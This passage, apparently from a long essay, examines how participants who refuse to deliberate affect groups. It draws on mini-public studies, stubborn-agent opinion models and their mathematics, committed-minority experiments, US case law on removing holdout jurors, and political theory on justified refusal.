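A forum on climate change in the Australian Capital Region provides a rare record of committed opponents taking part. Hobson and Niemeyer, in *What sceptics believe*, identified five kinds of climate scepticism among the people they studied, from general uncertainty to outright denial. *Clearing the air?* (Public Understanding of Science, 2012) reports that many sceptics shifted their position after working through climate scenarios and discussing them, but deeply held denial was hard to change. Niemeyer and colleagues add that the firmest sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were in the room, and left once they realized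 their views would not prevail. After they left, the group's reasoning improved, according to the researchers' measure.

### What the Deliberative Reason Index can measure

That measure is the Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer and colleagues used to score their 19 forums. For each pair of members, the researchers calculate the correlation *c* between the two members' opinions on statements about the issue, and the correlation *p* between their rankings of the possible actions. The pair's inconsistency is |*c* − *p*| / √2, the distance from the line *c* = *p*. Two people with *c* = 0.7 and *p* = 0 have an inconsistency of about 0.5, because they see the issue similarly but their preferences are unrelated. Two people with −0.4 on both have an inconsistency of zero, although they agree on very little. The researchers combine the results for all pairs into a group score, which would be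 about 0 for random answers and falls between 0 and 1 for most groups.

In one case, twelve people in Queensland discussed what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. At the start, they agreed on much about the forest but not about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers. The group's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 after the discussion.

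Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and deliberation added about 0.11 on average. Group-building had the strongest effect of any design feature. On a five-point scale, it ranged from almost none to sessions in which members worked out their own rules, with a briefing on good discussion in between. Each step up the scale went with a score about 0.08 higher, and the benefit was greatest on complex topics. More days of discussion did not raise scores by themselves.

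Most of this evidence compares forums that differed in topic, country and organizer, but one Swedish study kept the topic the same. A control group that only filled in the questionnaires saw its score fall by 0.12. Of the two groups that deliberated, the one that received a briefing gained 0.19 and the one with full group-building and mindfulness training gained 0.24. Deliberating helped there, but the extra 0.05 with the full training was small for groups of 22 and 26 people.

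In *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, Veri and Niemeyer (2025) added three Swiss cases, for a total of 22 mini-publics and 427 participants, and looked for combinations of features under which reasoning improved or failed to improve. Reasoning improved when ordinary citizens had group-building, plenty of time, no vote at the end and little direct influence on policy. It also improved when they decided a simple question, such as what to do about a bridge, and their decision counted. It failed to improve in short meetings that had no group-building and ended in a vote, and when the members were stakeholders (people with a direct interest in the issue) and the result was likely to affect policy.

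The finding about stakeholders matters most here, because people with a lot to lose are more likely to arrive with fixed positions, but it rests on only two forums. In Western Australia, members of support groups for genetic conditions discussed rules for storing tissue samples, and their score fell from 0.33 to 0.27, while the score of a group of ordinary citizens discussing the same subject rose from 0.21 to 0.50. In New Mexico, the score of landowners and officials who discussed forests rose from 0.41 to 0.48, which was not statistically significant. The finding about voting is also uncertain, since none of the 22 cases combined a vote with group-building, and groups that have built some trust may be able to vote without harm.

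The index would not identify a committed climate denier, just as it would not identify the widow who had promised to vote for the boiler. Of the 722 people who deliberated in the 19 forums, only 387 completed the surveys needed for the analysis, so members who left in disgust could easily be missing from the results. Niemeyer and colleagues use the Australian sceptics to illustrate how influence over policy encourages strategic behaviour, but they coded the sceptics' forum as having no connection to any formal decision.

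Better research designs can separate the effects of deliberation from the effects of recruitment, but only among volunteers. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with people who had volunteered but not won a place, and with a sample of the population. Members learned considerably more about how wealth is distributed than the unsuccessful volunteers did. Since both groups had wanted to attend, this difference is good evidence of what the assembly did for willing people. It does not show how the discussions would have gone with the critics in Rojon and Pilet's survey. To find out, researchers would have to get many such people to attend, by paying them a great deal or by making attendance compulsory, as it is for juries. Until then, the good results from mini-publics are weak evidence that deliberation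 can cope with committed refusers.

### Rejection from outside

People who reject an assembly and stay away from it can still defeat its recommendations afterwards. Sometimes they work for the authority that commissioned the assembly. One of Parry's interviewees dealt with an enthusiastic junior official and later discovered that more senior people wanted the process to fail.

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, convened its first citizens' assembly in 2023, on food policy, and received its recommendations early the next year. In 2025 the new governing parties, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, promised in their coalition agreement to continue such assemblies. That summer the Bundestag's president, Julia Klöckner, dissolved the staff unit that organized them. The public learned of this only in late November, according to *'A terrible signal'* (2025). The Humanistische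 Union, a civil rights organization that criticized the decision, reports that Klöckner dissolved the unit because the coalition could not agree on another assembly and because she wanted to avoid the impression that parliament was losing importance. The Bundestag could set the unit up again, but at the end of 2025 no new assembly was expected. German towns and states continued to hold assemblies and completed 52 that year.

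Klöckner's worry is common among elected politicians. Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians' attitudes toward initiatives like citizens' juries* describes a British poll in which many politicians feared that such bodies would duplicate their work. Members of the Westminster parliament had more reservations than members of the devolved institutions. An elected politician can sincerely believe that only voters should confer authority, so this kind of rejection isn't necessarily a refusal to reason.

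Other critics attack the assemblies' claim to represent the public. *Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), a report by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that their composition and group dynamics are defective even when the organizers are honest, and that they predict later referendums poorly. In British Columbia, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended a new electoral system in 2004 by 146 votes to 7. The following year 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the 60 per cent the provincial government required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39 per cent did. In Ireland, by contrast, 64 per cent of assembly members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66.4 per cent of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban in 2018.

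Policy Exchange's criticism is justified if an assembly's members already differed from the public when they arrived, as those of the Swedish food panel did. A difference in opinion at the end does not by itself support the criticism, because members spend weekends hearing evidence that most voters never see, and there would be little point in holding an assembly if this didn't change any minds. Organizers could check whether members differed from the start by asking them the questions from a national survey before the first session and publishing the answers.

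## How members who never change their minds shift a group's opinion

The widow who promised to vote for the boiler has one vote in nine, but she may influence the result more than that, because her neighbours adjust their opinions as they listen to one another and she never adjusts hers. Since the 1950s, psychologists, statisticians and engineers have studied how such members affect a group, using models in which an opinion is a number and people move towards the numbers they hear. These models leave out reasons, so they cannot show how people ought to deliberate. They are useful because people in real discussions not only argue but also drift towards one another's opinions.

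### Repeated averaging

Suppose five neighbours are estimating the probability that the damp beam will fail this winter. Each has an opinion between 0 (it will certainly hold) and 1 (it will certainly fail). In every round they all state their opinions, and each then moves to a weighted average of the five, their own included:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *wᵢ*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *wᵢ*₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*(*t*)

Here *n* is the number of members, *xᵢ*(*t*) is the opinion of member *i* after *t* rounds, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that member *i* gives to the opinion of member *j*. No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. This is the DeGroot model. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces it to the social psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot. French wanted to measure social power, meaning how much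 a member's first opinion counts in the group's final one. DeGroot wanted a simple procedure for experts to agree on a probability.

If one neighbour starts at 1, the other four start at 0, and everyone gives equal weight to all five opinions, they all reach 0.2 after one round and stay there, each having had one-fifth of the influence. If the neighbour at 1 instead gives all her weight to her own opinion, she never moves. Modellers call such a member a *stubborn agent*. In every round the other four move one-fifth of the remaining distance towards her, so after *t* rounds they stand at 1 − 0.8*ᵗ*. That is 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two, about 0.89 after ten and 0.99 after 21. She has given them no reasons to move, but they mistakenly count her opinion again each time she repeats it, as if it were new evidence.

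In a larger group, one stubborn member would pull the others to the same position, but more slowly. If the other 99 members are open, they reach only about 0.10 after ten rounds and need 69 rounds to get halfway, far more than most meetings have.

Two stubborn members who disagree make consensus impossible. If one of the five stays at 0 and another at 1, the other three settle at 0.5. More generally, if *a* stubborn members stay at 1 and *b* stay at 0, and everyone else weights all opinions equally, the others end up at *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever they thought at first. Two stubborn members at 1 and one at 0 would therefore bring 97 open-minded people to two-thirds.

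### Partial stubbornness

Few people are either completely open or completely fixed. In the 1990s the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a term for people's attachment to their first opinion:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *θᵢ*)[*wᵢ*₁*x*₁(*t*) + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*(*t*)] + *θᵢxᵢ*(0)

Here *θᵢ* is the stubbornness of member *i*, and *xᵢ*(0) is that member's initial opinion. A member with *θᵢ* = 0 averages opinions as in the DeGroot model, while a member with *θᵢ* = 1 never changes their opinion.

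Even a slight attachment to their initial opinions limits how far a completely stubborn person can move people. If the four neighbours who start at 0 each have a stubbornness of 0.1, the woman who stays at 1 can pull them only to 0.64, however long they talk. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they stop at 0.17. But this attachment also prevents full agreement when nobody is completely stubborn. If all five have a stubbornness of 0.1, including the woman who starts at 1, she ends at 0.28 and the others at 0.18.

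The psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out a problem with the early models. Averaging leads almost any well-connected group to agree, but real communities often stay divided. In the second part of their tutorial (2018), Proskurnikov and Tempo quote Abelson wondering "what on earth one must assume" to get a division into two camps. One answer is that some people are stubborn, but people may also divide because they listen only to those who already think much as they do.

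### Opinions that never settle

In both models everyone speaks in every round. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) instead models a society in which people meet in pairs at random times. After a meeting, an ordinary member's opinion moves part of the way towards the other person's. Stubborn members, who might be party leaders or newspapers, never change their opinions. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if stubborn members with different opinions influence the ordinary members, the ordinary members never reach consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating rather than settling at a compromise.

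In the simplest case, one ordinary member keeps meeting two stubborn ones, whose opinions stay at 0 and 1, and each time she moves halfway towards the one she has just met. In the long run, her opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only its average over time, 0.5, is predictable. A member's average depends on her position in the network. If four people stand in a line with the stubborn members at the ends, and the two in the middle talk only to the people next to them, the middle two's opinions average one-third and two-thirds.

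Two polls taken in such a society on different days could show a large change of opinion even though nobody had heard a new argument. Whoever chooses the day of the vote would also have some power over the result.

### Members who harden when they lose a vote

Negotiators often vote between rounds of talks, and those who lose may come back less willing to compromise. Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) added this reaction to the Friedkin-Johnsen model in *Intransigence or compromise*. In their version, members hold a series of discussions, each long enough for opinions to settle, and start each one with the opinions they had at the end of the last. They vote after every discussion, and the result is the median, or middle, opinion. Anyone whose opinion is further from the result than a fixed threshold becomes completely stubborn in the next discussion, while everyone else stays partly open.

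Wang and colleagues give an example with five members, equal weights and an ordinary stubbornness of 0.1. One member starts at 1 and four start at 0. If nobody hardens, the group converges on 1/5 over successive discussions. If members harden after losing, with a threshold of 0.4, it converges on 5/7, or about 0.71.

1. Before the first discussion, the median is 0. The dissenter is a distance of 1 from it, so she hardens. The other four are exactly at the median, so they stay open.
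2. During the discussion she remains at 1 and pulls the four up to 9/14, or about 0.64.
3. The group votes, and the median is now 9/14. The dissenter is only 5/14 away, or about 0.36, which is within her threshold, so she starts to compromise.
4. All five are now equally open, so over the following discussions they converge on the average of their current opinions, (1 + 4 × 9/14)/5 = 5/7.

The dissenter gains because she stands firm while the other four are far from her position and makes concessions only after they have moved most of the way toward it. The four unintentionally help her because they win every vote and so never have a reason to harden their own positions. A less tolerant dissenter, with a threshold of 0.2, would gain even more because she would hold out for two discussions instead of one, and the group would end at about 0.90.

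Hardening does not help when the two sides are equal in size. If half the members start at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5, and with any threshold below 0.5 everyone hardens immediately and never moves. Wang and colleagues prove that the group reaches consensus if the threshold is at least half the distance between the two most extreme starting opinions.

The 5/7 figure is a mathematical result about an imaginary group, although researchers have applied a related model of repeated discussions to the climate talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. A real majority might well stop conceding too when it saw that one person was conceding nothing. At the 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, most states gave up one phrase after another while Russia waited. Russia's veto is enough to explain those concessions, even though the pattern looks similar to the one in the model.

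### Experiments on committed minorities

Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The model averages opinions, which makes less sense when people must choose between two options, such as two words, because they can't move one-fifth of the way from one to the other. The best-known experiment on stubborn minorities involved such a choice.

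*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members looked at the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of confederates who always used a different name.

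In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, even one stubborn member eventually wins everyone over.

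Centola and colleagues explain the tipping point with a model in which people choose the name that most of their recent partners used. Participants behaved as if they remembered about the last 12. If 15 per cent of someone's partners use the new name, the chance that most of the last 12 used it is about one in 1,500. At 25 per cent, the chance is about one in 70. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch, and above some point the process sustains itself.

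Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal constant. None of their groups had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, and their model gives a higher tipping point for people with longer memories. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) suggests one reason for the wide range. In its model, people meet in groups instead of pairs, and a very small minority can be enough to tip the group if individuals are not very inclined to change their views.

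The tipping point also depends on what the minority is promoting. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar naming game among AI language models. Committed minorities could overturn a convention there too, but they had to be larger when the models already tended to favour the existing name. In groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents, the bias was so strong that the agents abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority.

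### Later tests and departures from averaging

Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, ran a variation on Centola's experiment with 20 groups of 12. In each group, two, three or four members were computer programs that first helped establish one option, then switched to the other and kept choosing it. In 16 of the 20 groups, all the human members eventually joined them. This is weaker evidence for the power of minorities than it looks, because the group earned its bonus only if all 12 members chose the same option. Once the programs had switched, people could earn it only by joining them. Some negotiations, including any that require unanimity, have the same structure, but most discussions do not.

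The experiment is more informative about how individuals behave. People were influenced by how many others chose each option, as in an averaging model, but they also tended to repeat their last choice and to follow whichever option was gaining support. About two-thirds of them hardly switched during the game. As a result, some groups stayed with the old option for many rounds and then changed almost all at once. In simulations based on these data, minorities above 25 per cent succeeded quickly, while those below 19 per cent had not succeeded after 50,000 rounds. Between those sizes, the outcome depended on how many other members were willing to try an unpopular option.

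A minority of that size has much less effect if its members are free to change their minds. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 456 Chinese university students for their views on three political questions, such as whether the trade war between the United States and China was mainly economic or mainly political. Students answered on a scale from 1 to 99, saw five other students' answers and their average, and could then revise their own, three times in all. In each group of about 28, the researchers identified seven students whose first answers were furthest from the rest and closest to one another.

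These minorities made up about a quarter of their groups, but they drifted towards the majority opinion and barely changed it. When the researchers arranged for minority members to see mostly one another's answers, they drifted less and pulled the majority slightly towards them, though they did not reverse the majority opinion in any group. All the students came from one university, but the comparison with Centola's confederates suggests that a minority's influence depends more on its refusal to change its mind than on its size.

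A group can also keep a bad convention when none of its members are stubborn. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, and they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for being out of step. A model based on individual thresholds correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of the groups. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived.

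The outcome also depends on how ordinary members influence one another. *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (Colaiori and Castellano, 2016) models a population whose members support A, support B or are undecided, and in which some supporters of A never change their minds. If arguments between ordinary supporters of A and B produce more supporters of A on balance, even a tiny number of stubborn supporters will eventually convert everybody. If such arguments mostly leave people undecided, B can survive as long as the stubborn group is small and enough people support B at the start. If they produce many new supporters of B, B will survive a small stubborn group even if very few people support it at the start. A better argument for B could therefore protect a group from a stubborn minority, provided that people listen to arguments.

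A limitation of all these experiments is that participants did not exchange reasons. They typed names, chose options or saw numbers. In a real discussion, people can also notice that someone is not listening and stop paying attention to them, whereas in the DeGroot model they always give that person the same weight. If the four neighbours halve the weight they give the stubborn woman after every round, their opinions stop at about 0.35 instead of reaching 1. Noticing her stubbornness limits her influence, but she has already shifted their opinions by then.

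### Medians and trimmed averages

A group can try to persuade its stubborn members, and some researchers are now testing whether conversations with AI can change fixed beliefs. It can also combine opinions in a way that gives extreme ones less influence. One method is for each member to move to the group's median instead of its average. Another is a trimmed average, in which members ignore the *k* highest and *k* lowest opinions and average the rest. (AI mediators that rank whole statements need other protections, such as bridging.)

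When one stubborn neighbour starts at 1 and four open ones start at 0, both methods keep the open neighbours at 0 for any number of rounds. The median of the five opinions is 0, and dropping the highest and lowest leaves three zeros. Repeated averaging would move the open neighbours to 0.89 after ten rounds.

Both methods fail when there are too many stubborn members. Suppose two members of a group of five are fixed at 1 and the three open members start at 0. Dropping the highest and lowest opinions leaves 0, 0 and 1, so the open members move to the average, one-third. They reach five-ninths in the next round and 0.98 after ten rounds. The table shows where the open members of a group of five finish if they all start at 0.

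| Stubborn members at 1 | Repeated averaging | Average without the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, dropping *k* opinions from each end protects a group against up to *k* stubborn members on the same side. *k* must be less than half the group's size so that some opinions remain. The median is the extreme case, in which members drop every opinion except the middle one, and it works as long as stubborn members are in the minority. The protection fails abruptly, because a single stubborn member beyond the limit can move the open members' opinions all the way to 1.

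These limits assume that everyone hears everyone else. When someone talks to only two people, both fixed at 1, the median of the three opinions is 1, even if those two are the only stubborn members in a town of 10,000.

Even within the limit, a stubborn member has some influence when the others disagree. Suppose four open neighbours hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a fifth is fixed at 1. Without her, the median and the average are both 0.3. With her, the median is 0.4, as is the average after dropping the highest and lowest opinions. She shifts the result by 0.1 but cannot shift it further by exaggerating, and the result always stays within the range of the open members' opinions.

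It also matters when a group applies the median. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the group uses a median when it votes, yet the dissenter still moves the consensus from 1/5 to 5/7. She changes the other members' opinions during the discussion, while they are averaging their views, and the median is taken only afterwards. To prevent this, a group would have to use the median while people are still forming their views, for example by collecting private estimates before anyone speaks. A median also doesn't protect a group from a walkout, because losing those members shifts the middle opinion.

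### When the stubborn member is right

Suppose the woman at 1 refuses to move because she has pushed a screwdriver into the beam, felt the wood give way, and knows it is rotten. If her neighbours keep averaging, they reach 0.89 after ten rounds, which is close to the truth, but they get there for a poor reason. If they use the median or drop the extremes, they stay at 0 until the beam collapses. If she were as open to changing her mind as they are, she would follow the same rule and move to 0 after one round, and then nobody in the room would believe the beam is rotten.

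The five numbers are the same whether she has tested the beam or just dislikes the people who want the boiler. No rule that uses only the numbers can distinguish these cases, so any such rule that stops a stubborn person from misleading the group will also stop a well-informed one from correcting it.

The harm done by discarding an outlying opinion depends on how often lone dissenters are right. Suppose the beam is as likely to fail as to hold, and each of the five, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. When they split four to one, the lone member is right about 23 per cent of the time, so ignoring her is usually sensible. But if the other four are all repeating what one surveyor told them, their opinions provide no more evidence than one opinion would, and she is as likely to be right as they are. A group should therefore be most reluctant to discard an outlying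 opinion when the majority all got their information from the same place. Wu's experiment with students also suggests that people who are open to persuasion already give up unusual opinions quickly, without any rule that discards them.

The neighbours can reduce this drawback by treating the woman's number and her evidence separately. They can leave her estimate out of the median and still send someone up to test the beam. If the wood is rotten, the other four will change their estimates and the median will move. If it is sound, repeating her claim will not have shifted the result. An obstructive member could abuse this by demanding one inspection after another, so the group would also have to limit the number of inspections.

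## Telling refusal to deliberate from honest disagreement

Anyone who wants to limit the influence of refusers has to identify them first, and a person who will not deliberate can look much like one who has deliberated and still disagrees. American judges have had to define the difference because a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, so one juror can prevent a conviction. If that juror refuses to deliberate, the judge may remove her and continue with an alternate or the remaining eleven jurors. But if the prosecution has failed to persuade her, removing her would deny the defendant a unanimous verdict. The judge has to find out which is true without asking what she thinks of the case, because jurors deliberate in secret so that they can speak freely.

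### The federal tests

In 1986 nine members of a religious group stood trial in Washington for fraud and racketeering. After a 13-week trial and about five weeks of deliberation, a juror named Bernard Spriggs wrote to the judge that he could not discharge his duties. When questioned, Spriggs said that he could not go along with the racketeering law, but he also cited "the way the evidence has been presented". The judge thought that further questions would intrude on the jury's secrecy, so he asked no more and dismissed Spriggs for refusing to follow the law. The other eleven jurors convicted all the defendants. The D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions in *United States of America v. Warren Brown* (1987). It agreed that the judge could not dig into a juror's motives, and concluded that he must therefore keep the juror if the record shows "any possibility" that the request for removal comes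 from the juror's view of the evidence.

Spriggs had asked to leave, but in *United States v. Thomas* (1997) the Second Circuit applied the same rule to a juror whom others wanted removed. Juror No. 5 was the only black juror in the drug trial of several black defendants. He reportedly shouted at the other jurors, called them racists, nearly hit one and pretended to vomit while they ate lunch. The other jurors disagreed about why he wanted to acquit. Some said he thought the defendants had sold drugs out of economic need, while others said he found the prosecution's witnesses unreliable. The trial judge decided that the juror would not convict "no matter what the evidence was" and removed him.

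The appeals court threw out the convictions. It held that a judge may remove a juror for refusing to apply the law, but only if the record leaves no doubt that the juror isn't just unpersuaded. A judge may thoroughly investigate an illness or a threatening telephone call, because the answer doesn't depend on what the juror thinks of the case. But a judge investigating alleged defiance of the law must stop once the evidence is ambiguous. The court left open whether the shouting and the feigned vomiting could have justified removal by themselves. In *United States v. Spruill*, it later confined the rule to cases of alleged defiance of the law.

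In the hardest of the federal cases, the juror may have been confused. Fife Symington, the governor of Arizona, stood trial in 1997 for lying to lenders. Eleven jurors wrote to the judge that the twelfth, a woman named Cotey who was apparently in her mid-seventies, could not follow the discussion, could not say what she had just voted on, and refused to discuss her views. The judge questioned all twelve, warning them not to reveal how the jury stood on the issues, and removed her as "either unwilling or unable to deliberate". In *United States of America v. John Fife Symington III* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reversed Symington's conviction by two votes to one. It held that a judge may not remove a juror if there is "any reasonable possibility" that the push for removal comes from the juror's views on the merits. In that case, the judge must send the jury back to deliberate or declare a mistrial.

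The majority opinion relied on remarks such as one juror's complaint that "we are blocked and blocked and blocked". The dissenting judge, James Fitzgerald, replied that the majority had picked a few partial sentences out of 101 pages of transcript, most of which described confusion. He also objected to the majority's suggestion that if Cotey had agreed with the other jurors, they would not have noticed how badly she explained herself. That was speculation, as he said, but it points to a bias in these complaints. Jurors don't write to the judge about a muddled juror who votes with most of the jury, because she doesn't delay the verdict.

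### California's test

The California Supreme Court considered the federal decisions but chose a different rule in *People v. Cleveland* (2001). Roshay Cleveland, who seemed drunk or drugged, had climbed onto the counter of a liquor store and demanded a gun. The jury had to decide whether he had intended to rob the store. On the second day of deliberations, it asked the judge to replace a juror who would not "apply the law". Ten jurors raised their hands when the judge asked whether anyone was failing to deliberate. They said that Juror No. 1 would not go through the five elements of attempted robbery and kept returning to the big picture, which he summed up as "no fault no foul". He told the judge that he had no problem with the law, only with the facts as he saw them. The judge replaced him with an alternate, and the jury then convicted Cleveland in less than two hours.

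The court rejected the "reasonable possibility" test as too restrictive. A California judge may make whatever inquiry is reasonably necessary and may remove a juror if the refusal to deliberate appears in the record as a "demonstrable reality". The judge should ask about the jurors' conduct, not the content of their discussion, and should stop once satisfied that the juror is taking part. The court's examples of refusal were announcing a fixed conclusion at the start and refusing to consider other views, refusing to speak to the other jurors, and trying to sit apart from them. A juror who reasons badly or disagrees about how to run the discussion is not refusing to deliberate. A juror who has taken part for a reasonable time may also say that further discussion will not change her mind.

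By this definition, Juror No. 1 had deliberated, though poorly, so the court reversed the conviction. Justice Kathryn Werdegar pointed out that the test is demanding. Several jurors had testified that Juror No. 1 would not answer questions, and that testimony would have been enough to uphold his removal under the usual standard for reviewing a trial judge's decisions.

Trial judges still mistake honest disagreement for refusal to deliberate. In *People v. McGhee* (2025), the court overturned three murder convictions and a death sentence because the judge had removed a juror who believed that the police had coached the prosecution's witnesses. Several jurors called this speculation, and one called it irrational. But two of the victims had described coaching in their own testimony, and a third witness said that detectives had offered to get a charge against him dropped. Three other jurors thought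 the deliberations were going well. The court suggested that judges who are told a juror won't deliberate consider reminding the whole jury of its duties before questioning anyone, and perhaps speak first to the juror under suspicion. In *People v. Engelman*, it had already told judges to stop instructing jurors to report colleagues who refuse to deliberate, because the instruction led jurors to police one another's reasoning.

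### One holdout under both tests

Suppose eleven jurors want to convict a man of burglary on the word of one eyewitness, and a twelfth, Ruth, does not. The table shows what a judge could do in four versions of the story.

| What Ruth does | "Reasonable possibility" | "Demonstrable reality" |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a day that the witness was mistaken, then says more talk is pointless | She stays | She stays |
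| Announces her verdict at the start, turns her chair to the wall and will not listen, though two jurors have heard her call the witness a liar | She stays | The judge may remove her |
| Tells the judge she would never convict anyone of burglary | The judge may remove her | The judge may remove her |
| Decides before the trial to acquit, tells nobody, and politely discusses every point | She stays | She stays |

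The tests differ only over the chair. Under the federal rule, Ruth's one remark about the witness protects her, because the other jurors may want her removed for doubting him. This makes the rule easy to exploit. California's rule is based on her conduct, so she can be removed for not deliberating. But the judge has to question more people to establish that she didn't deliberate, and the questioning puts pressure on a lone juror to give in.

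The third version resembles *United States v. Wilkerson* (2020), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the removal of a juror who had said she disagreed with the law and could not apply it. Her candour makes the case easy. Neither test helps with the fourth Ruth, who is in the same position as the widow with her promise about the boiler.

Both rules accept that some refusers will stay. Courts can tolerate this because the default after a hung jury is usually a new trial with twelve other people. A constituent assembly or a treaty conference cannot replace its parties, so mistakenly keeping a refuser may do much more harm there. Mistakenly expelling someone is also worse there, since that person may represent millions of others.

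### What holdouts do

Hung juries are uncommon. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) found that about 5.5 per cent of criminal juries hung. The National Center for State Courts reported an average of 6.2 per cent for 30 large urban courts in 2002, and federal rates are lower. In the 1966 data, the rate was 5.6 per cent where the law required unanimity and 3.1 per cent where it did not, so unanimity led to about one extra hung jury in every 40 trials.

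Few of these deadlocks seem to be caused by one obstinate juror. Kalven and Zeisel found that the majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten, and that jurors who held out to the end had generally started with allies. A juror who starts alone usually gives in, much as the unusual students in Wu's experiment drifted towards the majority. The National Center's researchers found that juries hung more often when the evidence was close, which is when we should expect honest people to disagree.

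Letting a group outvote members who refuse to deliberate also makes it easier to ignore people who have something to say. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington staged 69 mock juries for *Inside the Jury* (1983). Those that needed only eight or ten of twelve votes deliberated for less time and tended to stop soon after they had enough. Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy (2006) watched films of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could decide. They saw little sign that the outvoted jurors were eccentrics, though majorities sometimes stopped engaging with them.

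Some lawmakers intended that effect. Louisiana stopped requiring unanimous verdicts in 1898, at a constitutional convention that openly aimed at white supremacy, partly so that white jurors could outvote black ones. Oregon followed in 1934. Evangelisto Ramos was sentenced to life in Louisiana for murder on a 10–2 jury vote. In his case, *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Constitution requires unanimous verdicts for serious crimes in state as well as federal courts.

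Ramos's case also made the rules on removal more important. A Louisiana prosecutor who could once convict with ten of twelve votes now needs all twelve, so removing a single dissenter matters more. And since the federal right to unanimity now binds the states, defendants can argue that the stricter federal test for removal must bind the states too. The *Brief of Respondent* (2026) in a California case, *Olivarria*, presents the Supreme Court with the question of which standard applies when a judge has replaced the only juror who would not convict.

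### When refusal is justified

So far, the participant who refuses to deliberate has been in the wrong. The Second Circuit thought the same of jurors who nullify, meaning that they knowingly disregard the law, and told judges to prevent it where they can. But it acknowledged that nineteenth-century juries had refused to convict people under the fugitive slave laws, and contrasted them with the Mississippi jury that acquitted the killers of Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old, in 1955. An outside observer would see both kinds of jury doing the same thing, and could tell them apart only by judging the law and the verdict.

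Political theorists have made a broader case for refusal. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders drew on jury research showing that men and people of higher status speak more and are more likely to become foreman. She argued that if a group gives some people's reasons more weight before anyone speaks, asking everyone to exchange reasons will confirm the existing inequality. Mutual respect in such a group is "assumed, not investigated". She proposed that people first be allowed to give testimony, an account of their own situation that does not have to persuade anyone or appeal to a common interest.

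Iris Marion Young's *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001) presents an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist who refuses to deliberate and prefers to picket. The activist argues that officials often deliberate behind closed doors, and that even when the public can take part, people with time, money and education do most of the talking. The agenda may already exclude the options that matter, and the ideas everyone takes for granted may favour those in power. Schäfer and Merkel (2023), in *Emancipation Against All Odds*, add later critics' point that demanding arguments about the common good puts the burden on disadvantaged people to prove that a change would benefit everybody.

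A council might invite tenants to discuss the redevelopment of their estate after it has already signed the demolition contract. Tenants who stay away and block the entrance are refusing to take part in a discussion held after the decision was made, not refusing to reason about their homes. The parties that worried Popper and Rawls are different because they reject fair terms for other people.

In *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005), Archon Fung argues that people committed to deliberation may use pressure against those who refuse to deliberate, on four conditions. They must still want fair deliberation and act in ways that could bring it about. They must assume good faith until the other side shows otherwise. They must try persuasion first, and their pressure must be in proportion to how completely their opponents reject deliberation. Under these conditions, the tenants would have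 to ask the council to reopen the question before they blocked its doors, and one ignored letter would not justify setting fire to its offices.

These conditions are useful because they depend on what people did and in what order, which outsiders can often check. They would count in favour of the Irish members who obstructed the House of Commons after years of courteous argument by Isaac Butt, although it is unclear whether Parnell wanted to improve deliberation at Westminster or just to leave. The weakness is that each party applies the conditions to its own case. The eleven jurors in Cleveland's trial would probably have said that they had shown good faith and tried persuasion. A jury has a judge to decide such disputes, but tenants and their council have no neutral body to do so.

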